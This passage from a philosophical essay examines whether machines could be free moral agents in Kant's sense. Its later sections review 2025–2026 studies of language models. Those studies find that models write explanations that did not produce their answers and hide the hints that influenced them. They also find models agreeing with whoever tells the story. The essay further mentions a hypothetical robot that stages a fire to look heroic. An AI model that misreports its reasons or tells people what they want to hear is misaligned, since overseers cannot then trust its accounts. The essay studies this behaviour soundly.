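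Belonging to the same species cannot be a strict requirement either. In his *Anthropology* (1798), Kant imagines rational beings on another planet who can think only aloud (7:332). If one of them came here, kept a promise that was hard to keep and reproached us for breaking ours, we could judge it only by its words and conduct. We would presumably accept these as good evidence, partly because nobody had trained the visitor on human conversations, so we would have no easy alternative explanation for what it said.

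Kant also thinks a philosopher can experiment on anyone's practical reason (5:92–93). If a chemist adds alkali to a solution of lime in acid, the acid leaves the lime and combines with the alkali. Similarly, if we present the moral law to an honest man who is considering a profitable lie, his reason at once abandons the profit and sides with the law. This comes closer to a test than anything else in these passages. But the experiment assumes that the man has practical reason and shows which principle his reason follows, so the same answer from a machine would not show that it had practical reason.

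Kant describes children who grow up wicked despite an education that has done others good (5:99–100). People consider them born villains who can never improve, yet still blame them, and the children find the blame justified. Kant says this is possible only because we suppose that a free causality underlies whatever comes from a person's choice. When a model behaves badly, its developers change the training and do not usually reproach it, which suggests that they do not suppose this about the model. Someone who thinks the model is an agent will still ask whether the developers are justified.

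### What the three readings imply for machines

A complete physical explanation of a machine does not rule out its freedom on any of the main readings of Kant's two worlds. The readings differ on why this is so and on what could settle the question.

| Reading | Why physics does not settle the matter | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Two sets of objects | Physics describes only appearances | Nothing an observer could find. The machine's own consciousness of the moral law might settle it for the machine |
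| One set of objects, considered in two ways (Allison) | The physical description is not the only true one | Whether the machine judges and acts as a self-conscious subject, for which outside evidence is indirect |
| Two standpoints (Korsgaard) | Physics explains events, while freedom belongs to deciding | Whether the machine really deliberates, and whether we have good reason to hold it answerable |

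If appearances and things in themselves are two sets of objects, something unknown underlies every computer, as it does every stone and every human body, and it may or may not be free. With a language model, we would not even know how many such things to ask about. A company can run the same model on a thousand machines at once, and a single conversation can move from one machine to another. We cannot tell from the appearances whether one thing in itself underlies all this, or a thousand, or none that corresponds to the model.

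A milder version of this difficulty arises for people. In a footnote (A363–364), Kant imagines a series of substances that pass on their states and their consciousness, as one elastic ball passes its motion to the next. The last substance would remember all the earlier states as its own, although it had only just received them. So a person's continuous memory does not prove that a single substance underlies it. Someone who adopts this reading should therefore be as cautious about denying that a computer is free as about asserting it, although her consciousness of the moral law still assures her of her own freedom.

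On Allison's reading, we can consider a computer apart from the conditions under which we know objects, but we can do the same with a stone, so this alone does not make the computer free. Considered this way, the computer must also have something that its physical description leaves out. Schlicht quotes Allison's view that, for Kant, cognition is essentially self-conscious and therefore more than an elaborate procedure for turning sensory input into reliable results. On this view, a computer without apperception would have no self-conscious thought, so it would not be free even if its physical processes were completely random. A computer with apperception would not lose its freedom merely because engineers could describe every voltage in it. They could find evidence of apperception in how the machine connected and corrected its judgments, but they would still have to decide whether a subject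 was doing the connecting.

Physical causation matters least on Korsgaard's reading. Suppose an engineer runs a copy of an artificial agent overnight and learns that the agent will turn down a certain contract. When the original receives the same offer in the morning, it still has to work through the offer, whatever the engineer knows. If she tells it what the copy did, it has to work out what to do about that information too. A man whose wife knows that he will turn down a job is in much the same position.

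A pocket calculator has to work through a sum before it displays the answer, but it is not deliberating. To deliberate, an agent has to regard the outcome as depending on what it judges it has reason to do. Observers can collect evidence about this by checking whether a good objection changes what the agent does, and whether the agent still takes account of the objection a week later when nobody mentions it. For Korsgaard, such evidence could give us good reason to hold the agent answerable, though it would not reveal a hidden cause.

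Whether to hold a being answerable cannot be entirely our choice, however. Slave owners often treated the people they owned as things to manage rather than people to reason with, and they were wrong, because those people were deliberating all along. If refusing to hold someone answerable can be a mistake, something about that being must make it one. Korsgaard's reading therefore still depends on whether a machine in fact deliberates, though not on whether its actions have physical causes.

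## Whether an agent that could not do wrong would be free

An agent that really deliberates can presumably deliberate badly, and few engineers want to build one that does. In 2009 the philosopher Ryan Tonkens argued that this problem defeats any attempt to build a Kantian machine. Machine ethicists want a robot they can rely on to behave ethically, whereas Kant's moral agent has to be free, which for Tonkens means able to behave unethically. He added that even if engineers built a free agent, building it for our purposes would violate Kant's ethics. White quotes this second argument at length in *Autonomous Reboot* and tries to answer it.

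### Building an agent for a purpose

Tonkens points out that people develop artificial moral agents only for human ends. He infers that engineers would treat such an agent merely as a means by creating it, which the formula of humanity forbids. He also thinks it hypocritical to ask a machine to follow rules that forbid its creation. A machine that reasoned as a Kantian would recognize this and have to regard its own existence as morally abhorrent. To treat it as an end, we would have to give it rights and a standing like our own, and Tonkens leaves it to others to explain why we should.

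White offers an explanation based on conscience. Kant says that someone who has followed her conscience has done all that anyone can demand of her. So engineers who create an agent in good conscience, and then let it exist as an end in itself, do not violate the categorical imperative. White also cites Laszlo Versenyi, who argued in 1974 that the moral law directs us toward moral ends, not specifically human ones, and that the sort of body a moral agent has makes no difference. Versenyi thought that if we could build moral robots and didn't, we would be neglecting one of our natural gifts.

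White's appeal to conscience is not enough to justify building the agent. For Kant, conscience judges whether a person has really examined her action, and he admits that she can still be mistaken about whether the action is right (6:401). A conscientious engineer might therefore be wrong to build the agent. White's other condition, that the agent be free to exist as an end in itself, is more useful. A couple may have a child partly because they want someone to take over the farm. They wrong the child if they treat her only as a farmhand, but not just by having had the farm in mind. By the same reasoning, an engineer could build an agent for a purpose without using it merely as a means, provided she let it refuse the work. This answers Tonkens, though a company that sells the agent's work may not want to let it refuse.

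If building the agent is permissible, asking it to follow Kant's rules is not hypocritical. Even if building it were wrong, its existence would not be abhorrent. For example, a man whose parents conceived him to secure an inheritance can condemn their motive without condemning his own existence.

Versenyi's claim that we *must* build such robots is too strong. Kant's duty to develop our talents leaves open which ones we develop and how far, so a woman who could have designed a moral robot but became a surgeon has not violated it. Versenyi also concedes that nobody could make the robot perfectly safe, since it would need almost unlimited knowledge of what helps and harms people. White admits that his reply does nothing to solve this reliability problem.

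### The holy will

Tonkens's example of a reliable machine is a military robot that cannot refuse a sound order to fire. He says it has no free will because the rules in its program determine everything it does. In a passage that Chakraborty and Bhuyan quote, he says that human beings are moral agents only because they can violate the moral law and give in to temptation.

For Kant, freedom does not require the ability to do wrong. He describes a holy will as one that is incapable of any maxim conflicting with the moral law (5:32). It is above obligation but not above the law, since its maxims necessarily agree with the laws of autonomy (4:439). In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant even mentions *finite* holy beings, whom nothing could tempt to violate their duty, and says that for them morality would still be the autonomy of practical reason (6:383). They would be free, but they would lack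 virtue, which he understands as a moral disposition in conflict, and we could not admire their self-control.

If the military robot is unfree, a better explanation is that orders determine what it does although it cannot judge whether they are right. Its inability to disobey is not enough to explain this. A holy being would also be unable to disobey a morally binding order, but only because it saw that the order was binding.

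A self-driving car has no selfish interests to tempt it, but Bojanowski argues in *Is Perfect AI Angelic?* that even a neural network that always produced the right results would not be holy. In his view, a holy being recognizes the moral law as a standard, although it does not experience the law as an obligation. People recognize it too, even when they violate it. The network recognizes no standard and only follows statistical patterns, so Bojanowski denies that it can act even in conformity with duty. Whether training could give a network such recognition is open to dispute, but he is right that freedom from temptation does not make something holy, since a pocket calculator is free from temptation too.

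Powers wrote that a Kantian machine would have no weakness of will and no need for regret. Chakraborty and Bhuyan reply that the struggle with temptation is part of moral reasoning, which involves a "dialectic" between inclination and the moral law. They argue that an AI system has no will because it cannot undergo this dialectic.

The holy will is a counterexample, since it has no inclinations to struggle with, yet Kant calls it absolutely good. Kant also treats the dialectic as a fault. In the passage Chakraborty and Bhuyan quote (4:405), he describes it as our tendency to argue against strict laws of duty and adapt them to our wishes. A woman who never tried to talk herself out of a promise would lack nothing that moral reasoning needs. Chakraborty and Bhuyan also allow that a machine might acquire practical reason by learning and yet have no will, which makes no sense in Kant's terms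 because he identifies the will with practical reason.

### Benossi and Bernecker's dilemma

In their chapter in Kim and Schönecker, Benossi and Bernecker argue that a robot would have either a holy will or a will like ours, and would not be a moral agent in either case. A robot with a supposedly holy will would lack autonomy and free will. A robot with a will like ours would lack these too, along with the moral feelings through which the moral law affects beings who can resist it.

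They doubt that a robot could be holy in any case, partly because we can perceive robots, whereas God and angels are not objects of possible experience. They admit that this difference may be accidental. Kant makes a stronger claim, that no rational being in the sensible world is capable of holiness at any moment of its existence (5:122). But his reason at 5:84 is that a creature always depends on other things for its contentment, and so can never be entirely free of desires. This reason would not apply to a robot that needed nothing to be content.

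Benossi and Bernecker can use the dilemma to answer the objection that a robot doesn't need to feel respect for the law because God doesn't feel it. They can reply that Kant exempts only a will that cannot conflict with the law, and that robots seem capable of such conflict. But their main charge on both sides of the dilemma is that the robot lacks autonomy, which depends on their separate argument that the robot's law comes from outside it. Someone who rejects that argument could accept that a robot would have a will like ours and ask only whether it had the right feelings.

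### Whether wrongdoers are free

Kant can explain how a being that never does wrong is free, but he has more trouble explaining the freedom of one that does. He equates a free will with a will under moral laws. If this means that a free will acts on the moral law, a thief's will is not free when he steals, and we cannot impute the theft to him. In *The Metaphysics of Vice*, von Platz presents the problem as three claims that cannot all be true: freedom consists in moral self-determination, responsibility requires freedom, and wicked people are responsible for their wrongdoing.

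Karl Leonhard Reinhold, an early champion of Kant's philosophy, raised the problem in 1792 and suggested a solution. As von Platz explains it, Reinhold separated the faculty that gives the moral law from the faculty that chooses whether to follow it. He defined freedom as the capacity to determine oneself by choosing for or against the law. Under this definition, the thief is as free as an honest man. But the definition would also make Tonkens right, since an agent that could not choose against the law would not be free, and it would imply that God is not free for the same reason.

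The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick made the objection again in 1888 in *The Kantian Conception of Free Will*, arguing that Kant uses "freedom" in two senses without noticing. A person has more *rational* freedom the more she acts in accordance with reason. *Neutral* freedom is the power to choose between good and evil, and she exercises it equally in choosing either. Kant needs neutral freedom to explain why we may blame the thief. But he also calls freedom "a causality according to immutable laws," and Sidgwick thinks this can only mean rational freedom, because it implies that a free will actually follows its law.

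Sidgwick thinks Kant could not explain moral responsibility without neutral freedom. He also thinks Kant needs rational freedom to say that a good person realizes her true self while a wrongdoer becomes subject to the physical world. By Kant's own account, physical causes determine the saint's actions as much as the scoundrel's, and the scoundrel expresses himself in choosing a bad life as fully as the saint does in choosing a good one.

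### Will and choice

In the *Introduction to the Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant distinguishes the will in a narrow sense (*Wille*) from choice (*Willkür*). The will is practical reason as the source of laws (6:213), while choice is the capacity to adopt maxims and act on them (6:226). Kant says that the will is neither free nor unfree, because it only gives laws, and that only choice can be free.

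This sounds like Reinhold's view, but Kant rejects the definition of freedom as the ability to choose for or against the law. He grants that experience often shows people choosing against the law, but denies that such cases tell us what freedom is. He says that only the power to follow reason's law is really an ability, and that the possibility of departing from it is an inability (6:226–227). Similarly, a pianist who can play a sonata may also hit wrong notes, but we wouldn't define her skill as the ability to play right or wrong notes.

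If freedom is the ability to act on the moral law, a thief and a holy being are both free, though only the thief can fail to use that ability and does. Von Platz solves his puzzle in roughly this way, holding that the wicked and the virtuous both have the capacity for moral self-determination, which is enough to make them responsible, but that the virtuous realize it more fully. According to notes from his lectures, Kant said that the more virtuous a man is, the freer he is. Sidgwick's two senses of freedom then look less like a confusion, since one roughly corresponds to a capacity and the other to its successful use.

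Von Platz also identifies this capacity with humanity, the capacity to set oneself ends. If he is right, a machine that could set itself ends would already be answerable for what it did. However, he admits that he cannot make sense of a passage that matters a great deal for machines, in which Kant separates humanity from personality (*Religion* 6:26–28).

If the pianist hits a wrong note because she is tired, we excuse her. If the thief's desire for money overcame his reason in the same way, we should excuse him too. Kant denies in the *Religion* that desires work this way on a free being. He holds that an incentive can determine a person's choice only if the person has taken it into his maxim (6:24). The thief adopts the principle of taking what he wants when nobody is looking, rather than simply being pushed by his desire. His will is heteronomous because this principle comes from a desire,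 but he still chose it. Sidgwick's point about the saint and the scoundrel still stands, since the thief is no more subject to physical causes than anyone else.

Kant does not explain why the thief adopts this maxim when he could have adopted a better one. He says that the first ground of our adopting maxims is inscrutable (6:21). Von Platz objects to interpretations that rest responsibility on an inscrutable original choice, because the only reason to believe in the choice is that it would solve the problem. But his own solution leaves a similar question open, since it explains why the thief is the kind of being we can blame but not why we should blame him for merely failing to use a capacity. If we say that the thief chose not to use it, we attribute to him nearly the power that Reinhold described, even if, like Kant, we refuse to define freedom by it.

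### What is left to blame

Sidgwick's objection applies to Hooker and Kim, who hold that unethical behavior is not autonomous action because the reasons for it are incoherent. Suppose an artificial agent that manages a family's money pays the family's rent from a lodger's account, and explains that the family needed the money more. This reason fails their generalization principle, because nobody would give the agent access to an account if every agent did the same. By their theory, then, the payment was no more an action than a hiccup is, and the agent cannot be blamed for it. The same is true of any other wrong the agent might do. Hooker and Kim expect their concept of autonomy to help us assign responsibility to machines or their creators, but under that concept a machine could never be responsible for wrongdoing.

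It also makes the claim that truly autonomous machines are ethical less reassuring than it sounds. If we call someone a true friend only while he is loyal, no true friend will ever betray us, but this doesn't help us decide whom to trust.

Hooker and Kim could adopt Kant's distinction between having a capacity and using it. A night watchman who dozes off has not performed an action, but we blame him because he could have stayed awake. Similarly, an agent that could have acted on coherent reasons could be answerable for failing to. Hooker and Kim would then have to distinguish an agent that took the lodger's money on principle from one that took it because a faulty chip changed an account number. This is easier if they also accept Kant's view that people can adopt bad principles, and give up the claim that unethical behavior is never action.

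Chakraborty and Bhuyan conclude that moral responsibility must always lie with the people who design and program the machine. This follows if machines lack the capacity to act on the moral law, but a machine with that capacity could share the blame. Even a machine with a holy will could cause harm, for example by giving a patient the wrong drug from a mislabeled bottle. Kant says we cannot impute the bad results of an action to someone who had a duty to perform it (6:228). If the machine had a duty to give the patient his medicine and could not have known the label was wrong, we could blame only whoever had been careless with the label.

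### Training and character

Engineers can prevent a machine from doing wrong by adding a part that blocks forbidden actions. The roboticist Ronald Arkin calls such a system for military robots a "moral governor." White considers this close to a contradiction in Kantian terms, because an agent under such a governor is not autonomous. Developers can also train a machine until it never, or almost never, produces the bad option.

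The result of training looks more like good character, since good people find some options unthinkable too. When an honest woman sees her friend's diary on the table, the idea of reading it never occurs to her. The American philosopher Susan Wolf argued in 1980 that someone who cannot help doing the right thing, because she sees so clearly why it is right, still deserves credit for it. Wolf also argued that someone who cannot help doing wrong does not deserve blame. Kant would say that no free being is in that position, but he could accept Wolf's first claim, which resembles his view of the holy will.

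If the friend goes missing and the diary might show where she is, the honest woman will open it out of the same respect for her friend that had led her to leave it closed. A machine trained to be unable to open private documents would leave it closed. Developers could train it to make an exception for emergencies, and then further exceptions, until it did what she would do in every case they had thought of. Kant has a similar worry about people. He says that an aptitude acquired by long practice, without firm principles behind it, does not prepare someone for every situation or for new temptations (6:383–384). He adds that people who made a habit of virtue would lose some of their freedom in adopting maxims (6:409). Training that produces only habits would therefore be a poor substitute for character in a human being too.

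*What Can A Robot Teach Us about Kantian Ethics?* uses robots to challenge Kant on this point. It argues that we cannot morally want robots to be genuine moral agents, because we would have to make them capable of immorality, and that we should want only robots that simulate moral behavior. It then asks why we should want anything different for human beings. Kant considers a similar possibility in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (5:147). If God and eternity were always before our eyes, he says, we would not break the law, but most people would obey it from fear and nobody would obey it from duty. Human conduct would be like a puppet show, in which the figures make the right gestures but have no life in them. He would regard that as a loss, but he would not say the same of people becoming holy, because they would then do right for the right reason.

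It may be impossible to tell from a machine's record whether training has given it anything more than habits. White imagines a robot that stops cleaning the house to rescue a neighbor's cat from a fire. Until there is a fire, it may be indistinguishable from a robot that would keep sweeping, and he adds that a cunning robot might start the fire itself to look like a hero.

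## What present language models show about acting on principle

White's cunning robot has human counterparts, and Kant thinks the merit of our actions is hidden even from ourselves (A551/B579n). On his view, a woman who returns a wallet can't rule out hidden self-love as her motive, however carefully she examines herself, because people like to credit themselves with nobler motives than they have (4:407).

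Experiments therefore cannot prove that a language model acts from duty, but they can count against a particular claim about its maxim. If a merchant says he charges everyone the same on principle but raises his prices whenever a stranger comes in, he is probably not acting on that principle. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Kant allows that someone may adopt a good maxim and be too weak to follow it (*Religion* 6:29). But researchers can collect far more of it about models than about merchants, since they can put the same case to a model thousands of times and change one detail. Their experiments bear on whether a model can represent a principle, act on it, hold to it from case to case, and be aware of doing so.

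### Stating a principle

Present models can write down principles and apply them to cases. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave 640 dilemmas to several models, including versions of GPT-4.1, Llama and Qwen. In each dilemma, a self-driving car with failed brakes could save only one of two groups. The models either reasoned before choosing or chose first and explained afterwards. Another model sorted their reasons into sixteen kinds. Eight concern outcomes, such as saving the most lives, and eight concern rules or fairness, such as giving every life equal value.

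Explanations written after a choice leaned further toward outcomes than reasoning written before it. On a scale from −1 (every reason concerns rules or fairness) to +1 (every reason concerns outcomes), the explanations averaged +0.230 and the earlier reasoning averaged +0.052. Samway and colleagues describe the earlier reasoning as mostly deontological, meaning based on duties and rules, but the average they report leans slightly toward outcomes. The earlier reasoning leaned toward rules only in the dilemmas about gender and social status.

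Whether the models reasoned before or after choosing affected their choices as well as their explanations. On a measure of how often they saved the larger group, models scored 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they chose first, so the explanations differed partly because the choices did. The experiment is better evidence that writing out reasons first changes what a model chooses than that models choose for one reason and then report another.

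Samway and colleagues also found that models cited rules more when the groups were equal in size and outcomes more when they were unequal, which they interpret as switching between ethical frameworks. But a person could show the same pattern while following a single maxim, such as saving as many people as possible and otherwise not favoring anyone for their age or rank. The study's labels also fit Kant's distinctions poorly. For example, "Appeal to Law" counts as deontological, but someone who obeys the law only to avoid a fine is following a hypothetical imperative.

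The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg ranked moral reasoning in stages and put appeals to universal principles, which he called post-conventional, at the top. According to *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), models may invoke different principles, but they uniformly write in this post-conventional style, which may be a surface effect of training. Kohlberg thought few adults consistently reason this way, so by his measure the models do better than most people. That seems a good reason not to use it to test whether someone acts on principle.

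### Whether the stated reason produced the answer

Researchers often test whether a model's written reasoning explains its answer by asking a question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably made the difference, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) summarizes several such studies. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models, which developers train to write at length before answering, rarely mention the hints that influenced them. In 2026, Mirtaheri and Belkin applied simple classifiers to a model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Before the model had written any reasoning, the classifiers predicted whether it would use the hint as accurately as a second language model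 that read the finished reasoning.

Whether a model acknowledges a hint may depend on the kind of hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 percent of the time. Such selective acknowledgment gives a misleading impression of how the model worked.

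These results are evidence that models do not always act on the reasons they write down. But an unmentioned influence isn't necessarily the principle on which an agent acted. A tired juror may vote to convict because she wants to go home, or she may try to follow the evidence but less patiently than usual. Going home is part of her maxim only in the first case. An unmentioned hint could affect a model in either way, and results from logic puzzles do not show how often such hints affect answers to moral questions.

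*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests a model's explanations by asking whether they help other models predict what it will do. They help, but least in moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, where the improvement score was 6.0 percent, compared with 42.8 percent in a set of diabetes cases. About 7 percent of explanations from frontier models misled all the predicting models. A low score doesn't necessarily mean an explanation is false, since a vague principle such as "minimize harm" may fit too many answers to help much with prediction. But a maxim is supposed to guide action, and if nobody can use a stated principle to predict what an agent will do, there is little reason to think the agent acts on it.

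More recent models provide some similar evidence. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 100 scenarios with reasoning switched on and off, and asked for a verdict and the ethical theory behind it. In all five, switching on reasoning changed the stated theory more often than the verdict. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the theory changed in 9 percent of scenarios and the verdict in 1 percent. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the figures were 19 and 8 percent.

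If a model's verdict stays the same whichever theory it names, the theory may not produce the verdict. However, two theories can recommend the same action, and a person who sees this may cite either. Some of the changes in the named theory are probably noise, because when Madur repeated a request, the named theory varied in 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and setting.

People do badly on comparable tests. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to pick the pair on the far right. None gave its position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested that the position had influenced them, almost all denied it. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected.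 People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps, and some justified their "choice" by citing features that only the rejected face had. In a 2012 experiment, Hall and Johansson reversed some of the moral statements people had just rated. Most participants accepted at least one reversal, and many defended the opposite of their original answer.

Misreporting the cause of an answer therefore doesn't rule out moral agency, unless most people aren't moral agents either. But it does show that, for both people and machines, an agent's own account of its principle is weak evidence that it acted on that principle.

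### The same case told differently

Someone who acts on a principle should reach the same verdict when only irrelevant details change. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested this with 2,939 personal conflicts that people posted on a Reddit forum in early 2025 to ask who was in the wrong. One model rewrote each story in eleven ways, and GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B gave about 129,000 verdicts on the new versions.

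Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5 percent of the models' verdicts. This is no more than chance would produce, since their verdicts changed about as often when they judged the original story again. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3 percent. In a smaller test with 100 of the original stories, asking for the explanation before the verdict altered 22.8 percent.

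One man asked whether he had been wrong to question his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which often makes her anxious. Three of the four models found nobody at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three of the four blamed him. That change of verdict is defensible, because his confidence might be evidence of how he had treated her. A change is harder to defend when the narrator becomes "the main person" but the events stay the same. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten stories and agreed that every one kept the central conflict. Whether a model gives its verdict before or after its explanation also has no bearing on who was at fault.

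Reasoning models were not clearly more consistent. Four of them changed their verdicts 19.4 percent of the time when van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied how they asked for one. Newer models may do better. Madur worded each of ten dilemmas in two ways, and each of the five models tested gave the same verdict on both wordings for at least nine of them. But ten pairs are very few, and a paraphrase is more like the trivial edits, which had little effect on the older models either. We therefore can't infer from this result how GPT-5.5 would respond to a change of narrator.

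For a Kantian, reversing the roles in a moral conflict is a better test than rewording the question, because a moral principle has to hold for everyone in the same position. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a model to argue about moral questions, using rewards generated by the model itself. Training made its verdicts stable under changes in the order of presentation. But when given each side's account of a conflict separately, the model sided with whoever was telling the story in 44.0 percent of cases, compared with 45.3 percent before training. Four carefully chosen examples in the prompt, without any training, reduced this to 26.8 percent.

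If a mediator privately tells each of two neighbors that the other broke a fence, he may cite respect for property both times, but he isn't applying that principle. His conduct fits the maxim of agreeing with whoever is in the room much better. The role reversal experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a model isn't acting on its stated principle than a few changed verdicts in borderline cases. It also shows why stable behavior isn't enough to establish that a model acts on the principle it states, since a mediator could consistently follow the maxim of agreeing with his visitor.

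Wording affects people's verdicts too. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72 percent chose the program that would certainly save 200 people, but only 22 percent chose it when the options were described in terms of deaths. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their judgments about as much as it affected other people's. We cannot tell from these results whether people or models are more consistent, because the researchers used different cases, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected verdicts on their rewritten stories only from models.

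None of these experiments tests Keshet's doubt that a language model can hold itself to a correction. Testing it would require a model with lasting memory and later cases that nobody has connected with the correction, so separate answers to separate prompts can't settle the question.

### Reports on internal states

If a model could observe its own processing, its reports about why it acted might deserve more trust. This is hard to test by asking, because models have learned from human writing how people describe their thoughts. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, avoided this problem by planting a concept for the model to report. He first recorded a Claude model's activations when it received the request "Tell me about" followed by a word. He then subtracted the average activations for other words and treated the difference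 as the model's representation of that word's concept. Finally, he added it to the activations while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought.

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly. This excluded cases in which the model could have inferred the answer from its own output. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time at the best strength and location, and it never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Injections didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias toward yes doesn't explain its reports. But Lindsey warns that the model may have made up the other details in its reports, such as that a thought felt intrusive.

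Another of his experiments is closer to what Kant calls imputation. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to write it. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before the word appeared, it tended to accept the word as intended. The model apparently checks some trace of its earlier processing to determine whether an output was its own. This check is easy to fool, but so were the people who defended choosing a photograph they had rejected. For Kant, though, a matching earlier state is not enough for imputation, just as it is not enough to make a turnspit free.

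Critics doubt that the first experiment shows self-observation. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that in Lindsey's trials the model's state is unusual exactly when someone has altered it, so the model might detect only that something is odd. They added trials in which the prompt text alone pushed a model toward a concept. Four models with publicly available weights often reported these as injections too. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on the Claude models, so it weakens Lindsey's inference but does not contradict his measurements. They also describe Lederman and Mahowald's argument, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), that models can notice that something has happened without being able to identify the injected concept.

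Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, used an easier task to show how little a correct report may require. They gave the model OLMo 3 nine sentences, altered its activations for one of them, and asked it which one. Early in training, the model answered correctly 11.1 percent of the time, no better than chance, but a simple classifier could identify the sentence from the model's activations 98.3 percent of the time. By the end of its basic training, the model answered correctly 89.6 percent of the time. The classifier also scored 37.2 percent on an untrained network with random parameters.

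This kind of alteration evidently leaves an easily read trace, so a model could learn to report it without any general ability to inspect its own processing. The model's success also depended heavily on the setup, falling to 37.7 percent when Rubin and colleagues made the alteration a few layers later in the network. But the model only had to say *where* the change was, so their result doesn't explain how Opus 4.1 sometimes named the right concept. Neither side tested the most capable models of 2026, since Lindsey's Claude models all date from 2025 or earlier and these critics used open-weight models.

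Even if a later model could report every injected concept perfectly, its reports would cover only states that occur in it, and Kant denies that knowledge of such states reveals our motives with certainty. Being conscious of the moral law is different from knowing one's motives. A woman who returns a lost wallet may be sure that she ought to without knowing whether she is acting from duty or vanity. Poor introspection therefore doesn't count against a model's being a moral agent, and good introspection wouldn't establish that it is one, because a model could detect the concept "justice" in its activations without recognizing that justice requires anything of the model itself.

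### Ten criteria for a bus

Some philosophers respond to this uncertainty by giving up conditions that nobody can check. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, assumes that language models are not moral agents and asks when their conduct would be good enough for morally important work, such as driving a public bus. He proposes ten functional criteria:

- moral concordance: its decisions fall within the range that people can defend
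- context sensitivity: it responds to the morally relevant details of a situation
- normative integrity: it keeps to a set of values despite biases in its data
- metaethical awareness: it acknowledges reasonable disagreement
- systemic resilience: it withstands attempts to trick it
- trustworthiness: its record on the other criteria justifies relying on it
- corrigibility: people can correct it
- partial transparency: it gives a usable account of its decisions
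- functional autonomy: it works without constant supervision
- moral imagination: it finds good responses to new problems and can criticize bad norms

Partial transparency does not require the account to be true. Brophy accepts what he calls "sound confabulation," an explanation that justifies a decision well but did not produce it. He cites the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Joshua Greene for the view that people, too, often reach a moral judgment by intuition and find reasons afterwards. This is a fair reply to anyone who holds machines to a standard that people don't meet. Kant would agree that people often deceive themselves about their reasons, but he would still hold that it matters which principle they act on.

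Brophy also says that such explanations help people find and fix faults in the system, but this seems doubtful. If a bus brakes too late for cyclists because its camera is badly adjusted, even an excellent explanation of what drivers owe to cyclists will not help a mechanic trace the fault to the camera.

Brophy rightly says that functional autonomy implies neither free will nor autonomy in Kant's sense. All ten criteria concern what a system does and how it responds to people and circumstances. For Kant, all of this belongs to the sensible world, so it does not settle whether the system is free. Suppose two buses wait for a slow pedestrian and give the same good explanation, but only one acts on a law of its own reason. They would score the same on the criteria. Kant's malicious liar would score very low on integrity and trustworthiness, although Kant regards him as free and answerable.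 Meeting the criteria is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for freedom.

Passengers need not worry about a difference that no test can detect, but it affects whether we could blame the bus for an accident or only repair it, and whether its owner could sell it for scrap.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, also denies that behavior could settle an AI system's standing, but does not rely on Kant's two worlds. On this view, making a commitment means having a place in a practice whose members can challenge and sanction one another. However capable a system is, its performance and self-reports do not show that it has such a place. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give it one. Kant could agree that behavior is not enough, but he could not make an agent's standing depend on a social practice. On his view, a castaway with nobody left to challenge her is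 still bound by the moral law and still has duties to herself.
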